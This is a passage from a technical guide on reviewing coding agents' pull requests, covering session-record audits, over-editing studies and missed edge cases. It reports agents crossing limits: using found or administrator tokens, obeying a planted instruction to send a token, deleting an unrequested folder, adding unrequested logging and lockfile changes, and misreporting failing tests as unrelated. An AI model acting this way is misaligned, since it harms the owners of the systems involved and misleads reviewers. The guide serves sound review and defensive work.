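For the first three boundaries, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter between the agent and the service that blocks forbidden requests and logs them. He planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate. Because of an error in his script, those two conditions ran only with the gate, and the neutral-file condition ran only without it.

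| Boundary | No file | Rules file | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused route | 1 attempt, blocked | 0 | 1 request got through |
| Destructive shortcut | 0 | 1 run with attempts, all blocked | 3 runs with requests; the service refused them all |
| Planted instruction | 2 attempts, blocked | 1 attempt, blocked | 3 runs with requests, 2 of which sent the token |
| Planted package (never gated) | 0 | 0 | 1 run added the package |

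Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 gated runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs. Without a gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of the 60 neutral-file runs, two using Codex CLI and two using OpenCode.

Much of the agents' behaviour was good. They stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of the 45 runs where a route was refused. They asked a person for a decision in 28 of the 45 runs where a destructive shortcut was available. Claude Code crossed no boundary in any condition.

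The boundary results can't show whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour, although Dhuri concludes that it acted as advice. The difference between three attempts and two is too small to be evidence either way, and because of the script error, nobody knows how often agents with the file would have crossed an open boundary. One result does suggest that the file had an effect. In all five runs without a file and four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. With the rules file, that token never reached the service, although in one run OpenCode tried an administrator's token on the destructive route and the gate blocked it. Five runs per condition are too few to confirm the effect, and Dhuri was the only person who scored the agents' messages.

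The better argument for a gate is that it refuses a listed request whatever the model decides. A rules file only adds text to the model's input, and the model may misread that text or give the task priority over it. However, a gate does not stop requests that nobody thought to list. Reviewers can therefore use the rules file to learn what the limits are, but not as evidence that the agent kept to them.

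### Checking the session against the task

A reviewer who has the session record can check the agent's conduct in four steps.

1. Write down the requested outcome and the limits before opening the diff. The diff shows the agent's interpretation of the task, and after reading it a reviewer may find it harder to think of another. Limits may also appear in a rules file or in earlier messages. Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes lost track of earlier instructions, for instance by deleting something that the developer had asked them to keep.

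2. List every command in the session record that changed something. Include the agent's built-in tools for editing files, which a search for shell commands will miss, and look inside any scripts it ran, since a command such as `make clean` can delete a folder without naming it. Add any reading of passwords or keys.

3. Match each action to a permission. The requester may have asked for it, or it may be an ordinary part of the task, like running the tests. Check the target as well as the command, because permission to push to a working branch does not extend to the main one. The fact that the agent's settings allowed a command is not enough. It shows that the agent was able to run the command, not that the requester wanted it to.

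4. Inspect the affected systems directly. The session record shows that the agent issued a command, but the command may have failed or had wider effects than its output suggests. In Dhuri's study, one OpenCode run sent seven requests to the destructive route, and the gate's log confirmed that none had got through.

The following table, adapted from the categories of action that Qu and colleagues monitored, can guide the second and fourth steps.

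| Kind of action | What to look for in the session record | Where to inspect the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked files | Deleting, moving or overwriting; cleanup scripts | The working folder, compared with a backup |
| Git | Pushes, forced pushes, deleted branches | The branches and activity log on the Git server |
| Packages and settings | Installing, removing, changing permissions | The installed versions and settings on that machine |
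| Passwords and keys | Reading key files, environment variables or shell history | The access log of the service that the key opens |
| Outside services | Network requests, deployments, database commands | The deployment history, the database, the service's own log |
| Messages | Comments, emails, closed issues | The account that sent them |

In the `parse_amount` task, the agent was told to make the function accept "1,234.50" without changing how it handles any other input. Editing the function and its tests, running the tests and opening a pull request are ordinary parts of that work, but deleting the `imports_cache` folder is not. The agent could have done its clean run in a temporary copy of the repository, or moved the folder aside and put it back afterwards.

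The reviewer then has to find out what was lost. Even if the machine has a folder called `imports_cache`, the program may have created it on its next run after the deletion, so someone who knows the program needs to say what the old folder held. The program may be able to rebuild the contents in a few minutes from bank files that still exist. But if the folder held the only copy of those files, restoring it from a backup is more urgent than reviewing the pull request.

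The deletion doesn't affect the code's correctness, so the reviewer can judge the code separately. But the machine's owner needs to know about the deletion whether or not the code is correct.

### When there is no session record

The reviewer should first ask whoever ran the agent, because the tool may have saved a record on that person's machine and they may remember approving particular commands.

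Failing that, the reviewer can work out what the agent could access. A restricted container rules out most harm outside the repository, but an agent running in a developer's terminal may have had access to databases, cloud accounts and email. The reviewer can then check the places listed in the table's last column for activity during the session. Git servers, cloud providers and deployment tools often keep logs that the agent could not have edited.

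Deleted local files are the hardest to trace this way. A backup from before the session will show which files are missing, but without one the owner may notice the loss only when something stops working. Qu and colleagues avoided this problem by fingerprinting every file before and after each run, and a team can do the same for its own agents.

Reviewers should mark anything they cannot establish as unknown, even when a record exists, because the record may be incomplete. In 35.68% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues rejected, the agent was accused of failing to do something that it might have done outside the log. This was the most common reason for rejection. Likewise, the agent may have deleted something even if a partial record contains no delete command. Running the task again in an isolated environment will produce a clean record and perhaps a change that is safe to merge, but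 it will not show what happened in the original session. If that session may have exposed a password, the team should replace the password.

### Reasonable initiative and faulty requests

An unrequested action is not a fault in itself. No requester can list every step of a task, and an agent that asked about each one would be of little use. Tang and colleagues' record of broken constraints includes cases in which agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop.

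An extra action is easiest to defend when the task requires it and the requester can easily undo it. Creating a temporary folder for test output meets both conditions. Deleting a folder of unknown contents meets neither, and the maintainer could have answered a question about it in a few seconds. Telling the requester also counts in the agent's favour, because the requester can reverse an extra action that appears in the work report. Disclosure doesn't make up for everything, though. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent its token to the planted address, described the request as questionable in its final message, and explained that it had complied because the address was local.

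Sometimes the request is mainly at fault. A developer who asks "Could we paginate?" might want page numbers or continuous scrolling, and the agent's choice was plausible. Instructions can also conflict. The rules file in Dhuri's study instructed agents to implement exactly what each task asked, but also to require a special key, which prevents duplicate processing, for any request that might be repeated, and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. On ordinary coding tasks under these rules, Codex CLI added the key requirement to parts of the program where the task hadn't mentioned it. Its average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the scores of the other three agents in that part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri had not noticed the conflict when he wrote the rules, and he accepts that Codex's reading was defensible.

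An agent can interpret a request reasonably and still make the wrong change. The reviewer should reject code that doesn't do what the requester needs, and correct the request too, or the next agent may make the same choice. The reviewer should also consider what the agent could have known at the time. Tang and colleagues classed the loss of user data in the cloud sign-in case as a broken constraint, although they say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. The first deletion might have been a misjudgement about an unstated limit, but that doesn't excuse another change that would delete the data again after the developer had complained.

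The maintainer's request for `parse_amount` was clear and gave the agent no reason to delete `imports_cache`. The folder's name partly excuses the deletion, since programs can usually rebuild a cache. If the maintainer kept the only copy of the bank files there, the team should move them somewhere safer, regardless of who does the next cleanup.

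## Whether the diff contains unrelated files or unneeded edits

Besides the function and its tests, the `parse_amount` pull request changes two files that the maintainer never mentioned. The agent changed the logging level in `logging_setup.py` from WARNING, which records only warnings and errors, to DEBUG, which also records detailed messages for developers. It also upgraded a library in the lockfile. The tests still pass if a reviewer undoes either change or both.

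Developers often call this scope creep, but they use the term for four kinds of edit that need different responses:

- Necessary changes in distant files. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, describe a program that looks up a default component by name in a dictionary. Switching the default means editing both the dictionary and the setting that holds the name. If only one of them changes, the program crashes when it loads.
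- Extra tests and documentation. Reviewers often want more of these. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 63.2% of agents' pull requests changed code without updating any documentation.
- Harmless clean-up, such as reformatting a file or renaming a local variable. The program behaves as it did before.
- Unrequested changes of behaviour. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an agent that had to add one argument to a table writer in the astronomy library astropy. It also removed a class variable and added a method for reading tables, and its patch failed the hidden tests. A simpler agent had passed them with a 24-line patch that did only what the issue asked.

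One session can produce several kinds of unneeded edits. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to a date parser. The agent also reformats the parser's file, renames three internal helper functions and sets a fixed timezone in the CI configuration. It mentions the tidying and the timezone in its summary. The tidying is easy to reverse and stays inside the file the agent had to edit anyway. The timezone setting is a small edit, but it affects all colleagues' test runs.

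### Why mixed changes are harder to review and undo

A reviewer must check that a bug fix produces the right new behaviour and that a clean-up leaves behaviour unchanged. When a diff mixes the two, the reviewer must first work out which lines belong to which purpose. Jiang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Tao and Kim, in which people answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it as separate groups of related edits. Work cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that the share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files. Nearly 40% of the Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied combined several tasks.

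Unrelated edits can also cause problems after the merge. Suppose the team merges the `parse_amount` change as one commit, and a week later the DEBUG messages fill a server's disk. Reverting the commit would stop the messages but also remove the comma support, so someone has to remove the logging change by hand.

Mixed commits also make faults harder to trace. Developers use a tool called `git bisect` to search a project's history for the commit that broke something. If that commit contains a bug fix, an upgrade and a new logging level, they still have to work out which of the three changes caused the fault.

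Jiang and colleagues tested whether splitting a change into smaller commits helps with repairs. They collected 453 agent patches that had broken previously passing tests and used a tool to split each one. Two other agents then tried to repair the patches. With the smaller commits, one agent's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Splitting does not account for all of the improvement, because the agents were also told which commit `git bisect` had identified as the likely cause. The experiment did not directly test whether splitting helps human reviewers.

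### Measuring which edits the task needed

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu at Microsoft tested whether an edit was necessary by removing it and checking whether anything failed. This test is more direct than counting changed lines, which cannot separate necessary edits from unnecessary ones.

The researchers began with a patch that passed all the task's tests and split it into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and two runs count as one block if at most one unchanged line separates them. A new or deleted file is a single block. The researchers reverted each block on its own, leaving the rest of the patch in place, and reran the tests. They counted a block as needed only if a test failed without it.

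The score for a patch, which they call necessity precision (NP), is the share of its blocks that are needed:

NP = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k

Here k is the number of blocks, and nᵢ is 1 if reverting block i alone makes a test fail and 0 otherwise.

In their small example, the function `parse_date` raises an error on an empty string when it should return nothing. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, the fix, a renamed local variable and a line that writes to a debug log. Only reverting the fix makes the test fail, so NP = (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25.

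The benchmark replaces test files before grading, so tests that an agent adds cannot affect the result. Goel and colleagues therefore report a separate score for code blocks alone. In the `parse_amount` pull request, the two code blocks are the line that deletes commas and the logging change. If a test fails without the comma line, the code score is 1/2. The score excludes the lockfile upgrade because lockfiles count as configuration, so a perfect code score is no evidence that the lockfile or the CI settings are correct.

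The full study covers 7,660 successful sessions by 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 come from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Goel and colleagues graded the developer patches for the same tasks in the same way. Human patches also contain code that no test needs, so an agent's score means little without that comparison.

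### Bigger patches, but mostly needed code

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Most of the surplus is tests, because the benchmark stores the developers' tests separately from their source changes and so counts only the agents' tests in this ratio. Outside test files the ratio is 1.09, and for code blocks alone it is 0.86.

The agents' code also had a higher mean score for necessity, at 0.887 against 0.864 for developers' code. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no significant difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE the averages were almost equal, at 0.797 and 0.785.

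A mean of 0.887 implies that 11% of the code blocks in an average patch are unneeded. Reviewers should expect a larger share in longer diffs, because patches with only one code block score 1 by definition and are common enough to raise the average. Across all patches, 3,987 of roughly 15,200 code blocks were unneeded, or about 26%. For developers' patches, the share calculated the same way was 33%.

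Models with similar success rates can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59), so choosing a stronger model doesn't reliably give cleaner diffs. The agent software made little difference. The same models' scores in Claude Code, Codex CLI and two other tools stayed within 0.016 of their scores in the Copilot tool.

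The study also traced each block to the step in the session record where the agent wrote it. The agent wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks as part of what it presented as the fix. Only 154 came from steps in which it was exploring or debugging, so debugging leftovers, such as print statements or a logging level that nobody reset, were rare. The DEBUG setting in the `parse_amount` example looks like one of these leftovers. More often, reviewers will see an extra check or fallback that looks like part of the solution.

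### When no test needs an edit but someone might

If the tests still pass after a reviewer reverts a block of the diff, the block may do nothing useful, or it may do something useful that the tests don't cover.

To tell these apart, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts, called probes, that run the changed code on various inputs. They ran the probes on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block being tested, and on the developer patch. Of the 3,559 unneeded code blocks they probed, 89% changed the program's behaviour.

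| Result of the probes | Share of the unneeded code blocks probed |
|---|---|
| The developer patch behaves like the agent's patch with the block | 35.5% |
| The developer patch behaves like the agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| The developer patch matches each version on some inputs | 3.7% |
| The developer patch matches neither version | 4.7% |
| The probes found no difference | 11.5% |

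In the first row, the agent and the developers independently made the same choice, and the tests did not cover it. Deleting those blocks would remove behaviour that the project wanted. The second row is closer to scope creep because the agent changed something that the developers had left alone.

Goel and colleagues then recalculated the scores with a stricter standard, which also counts a block as needed if removing it makes the program behave less like the developers' version. The agents' mean rose from 0.887 to 0.925, while the developers' rose from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind. Under this standard, twelve models scored significantly below the developers, and none scored above them.

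Part of this reversal comes from the standard itself, which uses the developer patch as its reference. Any developer block that changes behaviour automatically counts as needed, while an agent's block has to match what the developers chose to do. An agent that handled an awkward input sensibly, but differently from the developers, would lose points. Under a third standard, which counts any change of behaviour as needed, the agents again score slightly higher than the developers, 0.978 against 0.970. That standard is too lenient because it gives credit for behaviour nobody requested.

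The study does not establish whether agents over-edit more than people do, but it does show that they rarely leave in code that has no effect. When an agent adds too much, the extra code usually adds behaviour, so a reviewer cannot assume it is harmless and skip it.

The reversion test can also give wrong results because it reverts only one block at a time. If two blocks guard against the same error, the test marks each as unneeded, even though removing both would break the program. Conversely, it can mark a pointless renaming as needed, because restoring a function's old name in one place while other files still use the new name causes a crash.

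No human reviewers have yet said whether they would want the flagged blocks removed, so Goel and colleagues instead checked whether the blocks lay outside every function the developers had changed. Only 43% did. The flag was still much better at identifying such blocks than block size, which was no better than guessing.

### What patch size and minimal fixes add

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the successful patches of 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developer patches. All 28 systems produced larger patches than the developers. The median system changed 121.78% more lines and 13.06% more files, and added 43.99% more branching.

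The line count is close to Goel and colleagues' ratio of 2.33, but extra tests explain less of it. Luo and colleagues looked for patches that edited tests or left behind scripts for reproducing the bug, and the median system had only seven such patches among its about 288 successes. Test edits and leftover scripts account for much of the extra lines in the most extreme systems, but Trae had neither and still changed 98% more lines than the developers.

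Luo and colleagues calculate a ratio for each task and then take the mean, which makes the excess look larger. Suppose the developers changed 1 line in one task and 100 in another, and the agent changed 10 and 100. The mean ratio is 5.5, although the agent changed only 9% more lines in total. The systems also date from November 2025 or earlier, and many run on older models than those in Goel and colleagues' study, so production code may really have been more bloated then. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm an improvement.

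*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) provides a cleaner measure of excess edits. The researchers created 400 tasks by inserting one or two small bugs into correct functions, so they knew that the minimal fix was to reverse those bugs. They counted the tokens (words and symbols of code) a model changed, as a share of the function's length, and subtracted the share that the minimal fix changes. For example, if the minimal fix changes 1 token in a 100-token function and a model changes 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, which is close to the average they found, 0.195.

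In one task, the correct fix changes one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including new input checks and a routine for resampling curves. Both versions pass the same five tests.

Zhu and colleagues sorted 530 of the most excessive repairs by type, and a repair could have more than one type. In 64.2%, the model added broad checks or fallbacks. In 63.2%, it solved the whole problem again from scratch instead of repairing the fault. In 34.7%, it changed the function's return value or side effects, which is the type of change most likely to break other code.

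These results look worse for the models than Goel and colleagues' do, partly because of the task. The functions average about ten lines, and the prompt asked the model to "fix and complete" one, which invites additions. The measures also differ. If a model rewrites a whole function in one unbroken run of lines, the reversion test counts the run as a single needed block, even if only one line mattered. A change can therefore get a good necessity score and still contain the excess that Zhu and colleagues measured. Their measure can overstate the excess by penalising a valid alternative fix. When they had a person audit 100 large repairs, 82.3% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits and the rest were legitimate alternatives.

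In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of correct repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal changes produced patches about as large as those from systems without such an instruction. However, they compared different systems, while Zhu and colleagues tested the same models with and without the instruction. The instruction is only one sentence long and is worth including, but nobody has shown that it works as well across a whole repository.

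*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted changes to unrelated files directly, on small, artificial tasks with models from 2025. When agents had to write a single function, they modified an unrelated file in at most 3.2% of runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 modified one in 1.0% of runs and created a file nobody had requested in 4.7%. Results were worse on tasks that involved moving or deleting files, where unrelated modifications ranged from 1.0% to 21.5% of runs and unrequested deletions from 8.0% to 24.0% across two other agents and three models. The file list therefore deserves a more careful look when an agent was told to reorganise files than when it was told to fix a function.

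### Removing the excess automatically

If unneeded edits can be found by reverting them, a program could in principle remove them before a reviewer sees the patch. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of removing them on SWE-bench Verified, without using the benchmark's own tests to choose what to remove. They judged the results by the stricter standard.

The first was a self-audit. A model was asked to justify every block of its own finished diff, and the blocks it could not justify were removed. In a few cases, a related model was asked instead. The second was pruning by tests. A program reverted each code block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

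| | Self-audit | Pruning by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 1,238 of 13,729 | 863 of 5,060 |
| Share of the removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of all unneeded blocks that it removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Retested patches that still passed | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Pruning found nearly twice the share of unneeded blocks that the self-audit did, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and it broke about one patch in nine. Most of the wrongly removed blocks implemented behaviour that neither set of tests exercised. Pruning also needed a test command from the agent that the researchers could rerun reliably, which excluded more than half of the patches. The self-audit did less damage but missed about two-thirds of the excess. Removing only the blocks that both methods flagged gave 67.7% accuracy, hardly better than the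 self-audit alone. Stopping the agent when its own tests first passed made almost no difference, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to shorten finished patches, using pairs of bloated and concise versions of the same fix. Patches from four repair systems changed an average of 242% more lines than the developers' patches before shortening, and 4% more afterwards. When the tool kept the shorter version only if it passed the tests, each system solved 23 to 42 more tasks. This is the best result so far, but a team with weaker tests than the benchmark's cannot rely on that check to the same extent. When the tool shortened everything, the patches also added about 40% fewer lines, net of deletions, than the developers' own, and some of what it cut may have been wanted behaviour that no test covers.

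For now, a reviewer can use such tools to find blocks worth asking about. If the tools deleted code unattended, those deletions would also be unrequested changes.

### Going through the diff

1. Read the file list before any code. `git diff --stat` shows which files changed and by how much, and `git diff --summary` shows new, deleted and renamed files and changed file permissions. GitHub suggests spending the first minute or two of a review on the file list and the size of the diff, to decide how deep the review needs to go.

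2. Give every file a reason. It may contain the requested change, it may have to change because of it, or it may test or document it. Search for the connection before rejecting a distant file, since a renamed setting can require edits in a dozen places. The pull request description may not help. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), 22.0% of the mismatches between description and code were descriptions that left out significant changes.

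3. Look next at the files that people tend to scroll past. In a lockfile, check which packages changed version and whether the task called for it. For configuration, ask who else it affects. A changed permission may make a file executable or give a CI workflow write access it did not have. If a tool generates a file, run the tool again and compare the output, because an agent may have edited the result by hand. GitHub recommends reading changes to CI, test settings and build scripts before the application code. An edit there can also weaken the tests, which is a more serious matter than an untidy diff.

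4. Try reverting the doubtful blocks. Run the tests on the full patch first, to be sure that they pass on this machine. Then, in a separate copy, restore the original version of a file with `git restore --source=BASE`, where BASE is the commit the agent started from. Adding `-p` restores single blocks. A failure usually means that something depends on the edit, though it may only mean that the partial patch no longer loads. If the tests pass, ask the agent or its user what the edit is for. When several edits look doubtful, revert them together as well, in case one was covering for another.

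5. Ask for a split if the change serves several purposes. GitHub's threshold is more than five unrelated files, or a purpose that the reviewer cannot state in one sentence. These are rules of thumb and nobody has tested them, but the request is cheap when an agent does the work. Each resulting commit should leave the program able to run, as the Linux kernel project requires of its contributors. This needs checking: Jiang and colleagues found that four existing splitting methods produced at least one version that would not load in 20.6% to 37.4% of cases.

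In the `parse_amount` pull request, a reviewer can spot the unrelated file, `logging_setup.py`, from the file list. The agent wasn't asked to change logging, and all 214 tests still pass when that file is reverted. The new logging level could do harm in a program that imports bank files, because detailed messages may include account numbers or amounts that should not be in a log. The agent should remove the change.

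Reverting the lockfile takes more care because restoring the file does not change the software already installed on the reviewer's machine. The reviewer has to reinstall the old version of the library before running the tests, or they will run against the new one. The tests also pass with the old version installed. The upgrade may still be a good idea, for instance if it fixes a security problem, but every part of the program that uses the library could behave differently after it. If the maintainer wants the upgrade, it can go into a separate pull request, so that reverting it later would not also remove the comma support.

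## Whether edge cases were skipped without saying so

In the `parse_amount` pull request, the line that deletes commas has a worse fault than the logging or lockfile changes. Much of Europe uses a comma as the decimal point, so a bank file may contain "12,50" for twelve and a half euros. The old function raised an error on that text, but the new one deletes the comma and returns 1250 instead of 12.50.

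| Text | Before the change | After the change | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1234.50" | 1234.50 | 1234.50 | 1234.50 |
| "1,234.50" | error | 1234.50 | 1234.50 |
| "12,50" | error | 1250 | error |
| "1.234,50" | error | 1.2345 | error |
| "" (empty) | error | error | error |

The agent's change produces new results for "12,50" and "1.234,50", although the maintainer had said to leave the handling of other input alone. An error would draw attention to the bad row, but a wrong number can enter the accounts unnoticed. CI passed because none of the 214 tests that ran expects an error for such text. The agent's work report does not mention the new behaviour.

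An edge case is an unusual but possible input or condition, such as "12,50", an empty list, a missing file or a request that arrives twice.

### How an omission survives the agent's own checks

As Sion and April describe, an agent that misreads a task can write tests with the same error and stop when they pass. In the example, the agent seems to have read the task as "ignore commas". Tests of "1,234.50" and "12,345,678.00" both pass under that reading. The agent could add dozens of similar tests without finding the fault, because that reading gives it no reason to try a comma in the wrong place.

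*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's own tests reveal about its work. Ten coding agents built 73 software features in stages, with each agent extending its own code from the stage before. At every stage, the agent received a written specification with acceptance criteria. Hidden tests then checked the result, but the agent was not told whether it had passed.

The agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in the study, the pass rate was 68.6% when its last test run succeeded and 68.1% when that run failed. The agent's final test result was therefore a very weak predictor of whether the stage was correct.

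Many of the failures came from errors the agent had carried over from an earlier stage. To exclude those, Wang and colleagues looked only at stages that came first or followed a stage the agent had passed. In 239 of these stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent's own tests passed and its checks exercised every acceptance criterion. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation explained 24.3%.

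The agents had enough information to avoid these failures. One of the researchers randomly sampled 60 such stages and looked up the first expectation the agent's code had failed to meet in each. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations outright and implied 12, and the other 14 followed from the existing code. A language model that could see the hidden tests had written the specifications, so they left less to guess than ordinary requests do.

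In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair. Language models assigned these labels, but a researcher who independently labelled 60 of the stages agreed with them on 56. The experiment withheld the feedback that a user or a CI system would normally give, so errors would probably not last as long in supervised work.

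The agents were better at preserving the repository's existing behaviour, which they broke in only 3.3% of the runs where the complete new feature passed its tests.

Wang and colleagues also found that the agent's last test run failed in 367 stages, and that in 321 of those the agent explained the failure as unrelated or already present. It had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. A reviewer who sees this explanation should run the test on the commit the agent started from, which is a quick check.

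### Missed, mishandled, hidden or disclosed

A gap in the handling of edge cases can arise in four ways, and each calls for a different response from the reviewer:

- The agent never considered the case. Neither the code, the tests nor the session record contains any trace of it. The reviewer should suspect that the agent missed related cases too.
- The agent considered the case and handled it wrongly. There is a branch or a check for it, often with a test, so the code looks careful. The reviewer has to try inputs that might get past the check.
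- The code hides the failure. It catches an error and continues, or substitutes a default value, so the program appears to work. The reviewer should find out who relied on the error.
- The agent disclosed the limitation. The work report or a comment states which inputs the code does not handle. The reviewer can then decide whether that is acceptable.

A hidden failure in `parse_amount` might look like this:

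```python
try:
    return float(text)
except ValueError:
    return 0.0
```

With this code, the importer would record a malformed amount as a payment of zero instead of stopping, and someone would have to notice that the totals were wrong. A default value can be sensible, for example when an optional setting is missing, but the requester should know about it.

The comma fault probably belongs in the first group, although a reviewer can't confirm that from the diff alone. If the session record shows that the agent tried "12,50" and saw 1250, the agent knew about the case and didn't report it. If the work report had included the sentence "commas are removed wherever they appear, so 12,50 is read as 1250", the maintainer could have rejected the change within seconds. The code would still be wrong, but the fault would be much less likely to reach the accounts. An agent can also claim in its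 report that the code handles more conditions than it does, so a reviewer still needs to test the cases listed there.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, sorted security faults in a similar way. They ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks in Python and collected 1,030 usable results. Automated tools flagged 252 patches that passed the functional checks but might be insecure, and manual review confirmed 170 of them.

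| Type of fault | Share of the 170 | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 48.2% | Left out a defence that the task required |
| Introduction | 30.6% | Created a weakness that was not there before |
| Inadequacy | 21.2% | Added a defence that an attacker can get around |

In one task, the agent had to stop outside input from reaching a shell command. It added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In another example, the agent tried to confine a program to one folder by comparing file paths as plain text, which is inadequate because it can accept `/data-private` as part of `/data`.

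The inadequate defences had the highest average exploitability score, 17.7 out of 100, compared with 10.7 for omissions. The score comes from pattern matching with weights the researchers chose, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it supports testing a defence against known ways around it instead of only confirming that the defence exists.

These percentages do not estimate how often current agents make such mistakes, because all seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, and the researchers deliberately picked later tasks to fill gaps in their categories. The "omission" category describes the finished patch, so the agent may have thought of the defence and left it out. In the systems that included an AI reviewer, the reviewer rarely flagged the fault. But the sample contains only faults that remained in the final patch, so the reviewers may have caught others.

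### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing what they do. It can find a fault that no existing test covers, because the second version supplies the expected results. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* introduced PatchDiff, a tool that applies this method to agents' patches. The paper compared each of 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the developer patch for the same task.

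Random inputs would mostly miss the changed code, so PatchDiff works towards it in stages:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. The first function outside the test files on each route becomes a target. Developers usually have clear expectations of such functions, since they call them directly.
2. It picks up to ten targets, preferring those with the shortest route to the change.
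3. It gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. The model makes ten attempts per target and can repair tests that fail under both.
4. It runs each successful test 20 times under each patch and discards any that does not pass every time under at least one of them.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%. One was meant to fix an error in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. SymPy does not allow points with imaginary coordinates, but when a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also rejected ordinary points. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false error but also let imaginary coordinates through. PatchDiff exposed this by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version rejects.

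A difference is not necessarily a fault. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They could not judge the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour. If the sample is representative, about 11% of passing patches were wrong, including some the researchers had already found by other means.

| Why the 22 patches were wrong | Patches |
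|---|---|
| The fix broke something that had worked before | 11 |
| The fix did not cover all the inputs in the issue | 6 |
| The patch contained an unrelated and harmful change | 3 |
| The code contained a plain error | 2 |

One of the six partial fixes was in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A setting was supposed to accept any fraction between 0 and 1, but the code raised an error. The agent corrected only some of the places that used the setting, so some fractions still failed.

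Partial fixes matter, but agents more often changed too much or implemented the same change differently. Of the differences among the 77 patches, 5.2% came from a change missing from the agent's version, 27.3% from extra changes, and 46.8% from different implementations of the same change. In the remaining 20.8%, the two patches had no change in common. A reviewer who looks only for missing branches would overlook most of these differences. The comma fault is also an error in what the code does, with no line obviously missing from the diff.

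The repair tools in this study date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current agents, though the method is less dated. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general test generators found none. Technical problems explain part of that gap, since one generator produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for 40.

A reviewer seldom has a developer's patch for comparison, but always has the code from before the change. The reviewer can use it to check whether the agent altered behaviour that should have stayed the same, but not whether new behaviour is right, because the old code lacks that behaviour.

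### Faults that nobody had described

Some edge cases do not follow from the request, so the developer has to foresee them. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 212 pairs of real pull requests. In each pair, the second pull request fixed a fault that the first had introduced. The agent received only the first task, and the researchers then ran the tests from both pull requests on its patch.

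In one pair, the task was to reorder some steps in building a class. Users of the library could supply the class's fields through a generator, a Python object that yields its values only once. In the new order, the code read the generator twice, and it was empty the second time. The developers later fixed this with one line that stores the values first. All eleven models in the study missed the bug.

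On average, the models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but they both completed it and avoided the later fault in only 14.8%. When five of the models received a description of the fault, they repaired it in 91.2% of cases. As in FEATUREARC, the agents could usually fix a problem once someone had pointed it out.

The study shows that a reviewer cannot rely on the agent to catch what a human author would miss. It does not show that agents foresee faults less well than people do, because human developers had made every one of these mistakes, and the median fault went unrepaired for 88 days. A fair comparison would also need to include changes that people got right.

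The models completed the task and avoided the fault in 12.5% of cases where the fault produced a wrong result without raising an error, compared with 18.5% where it raised an error.

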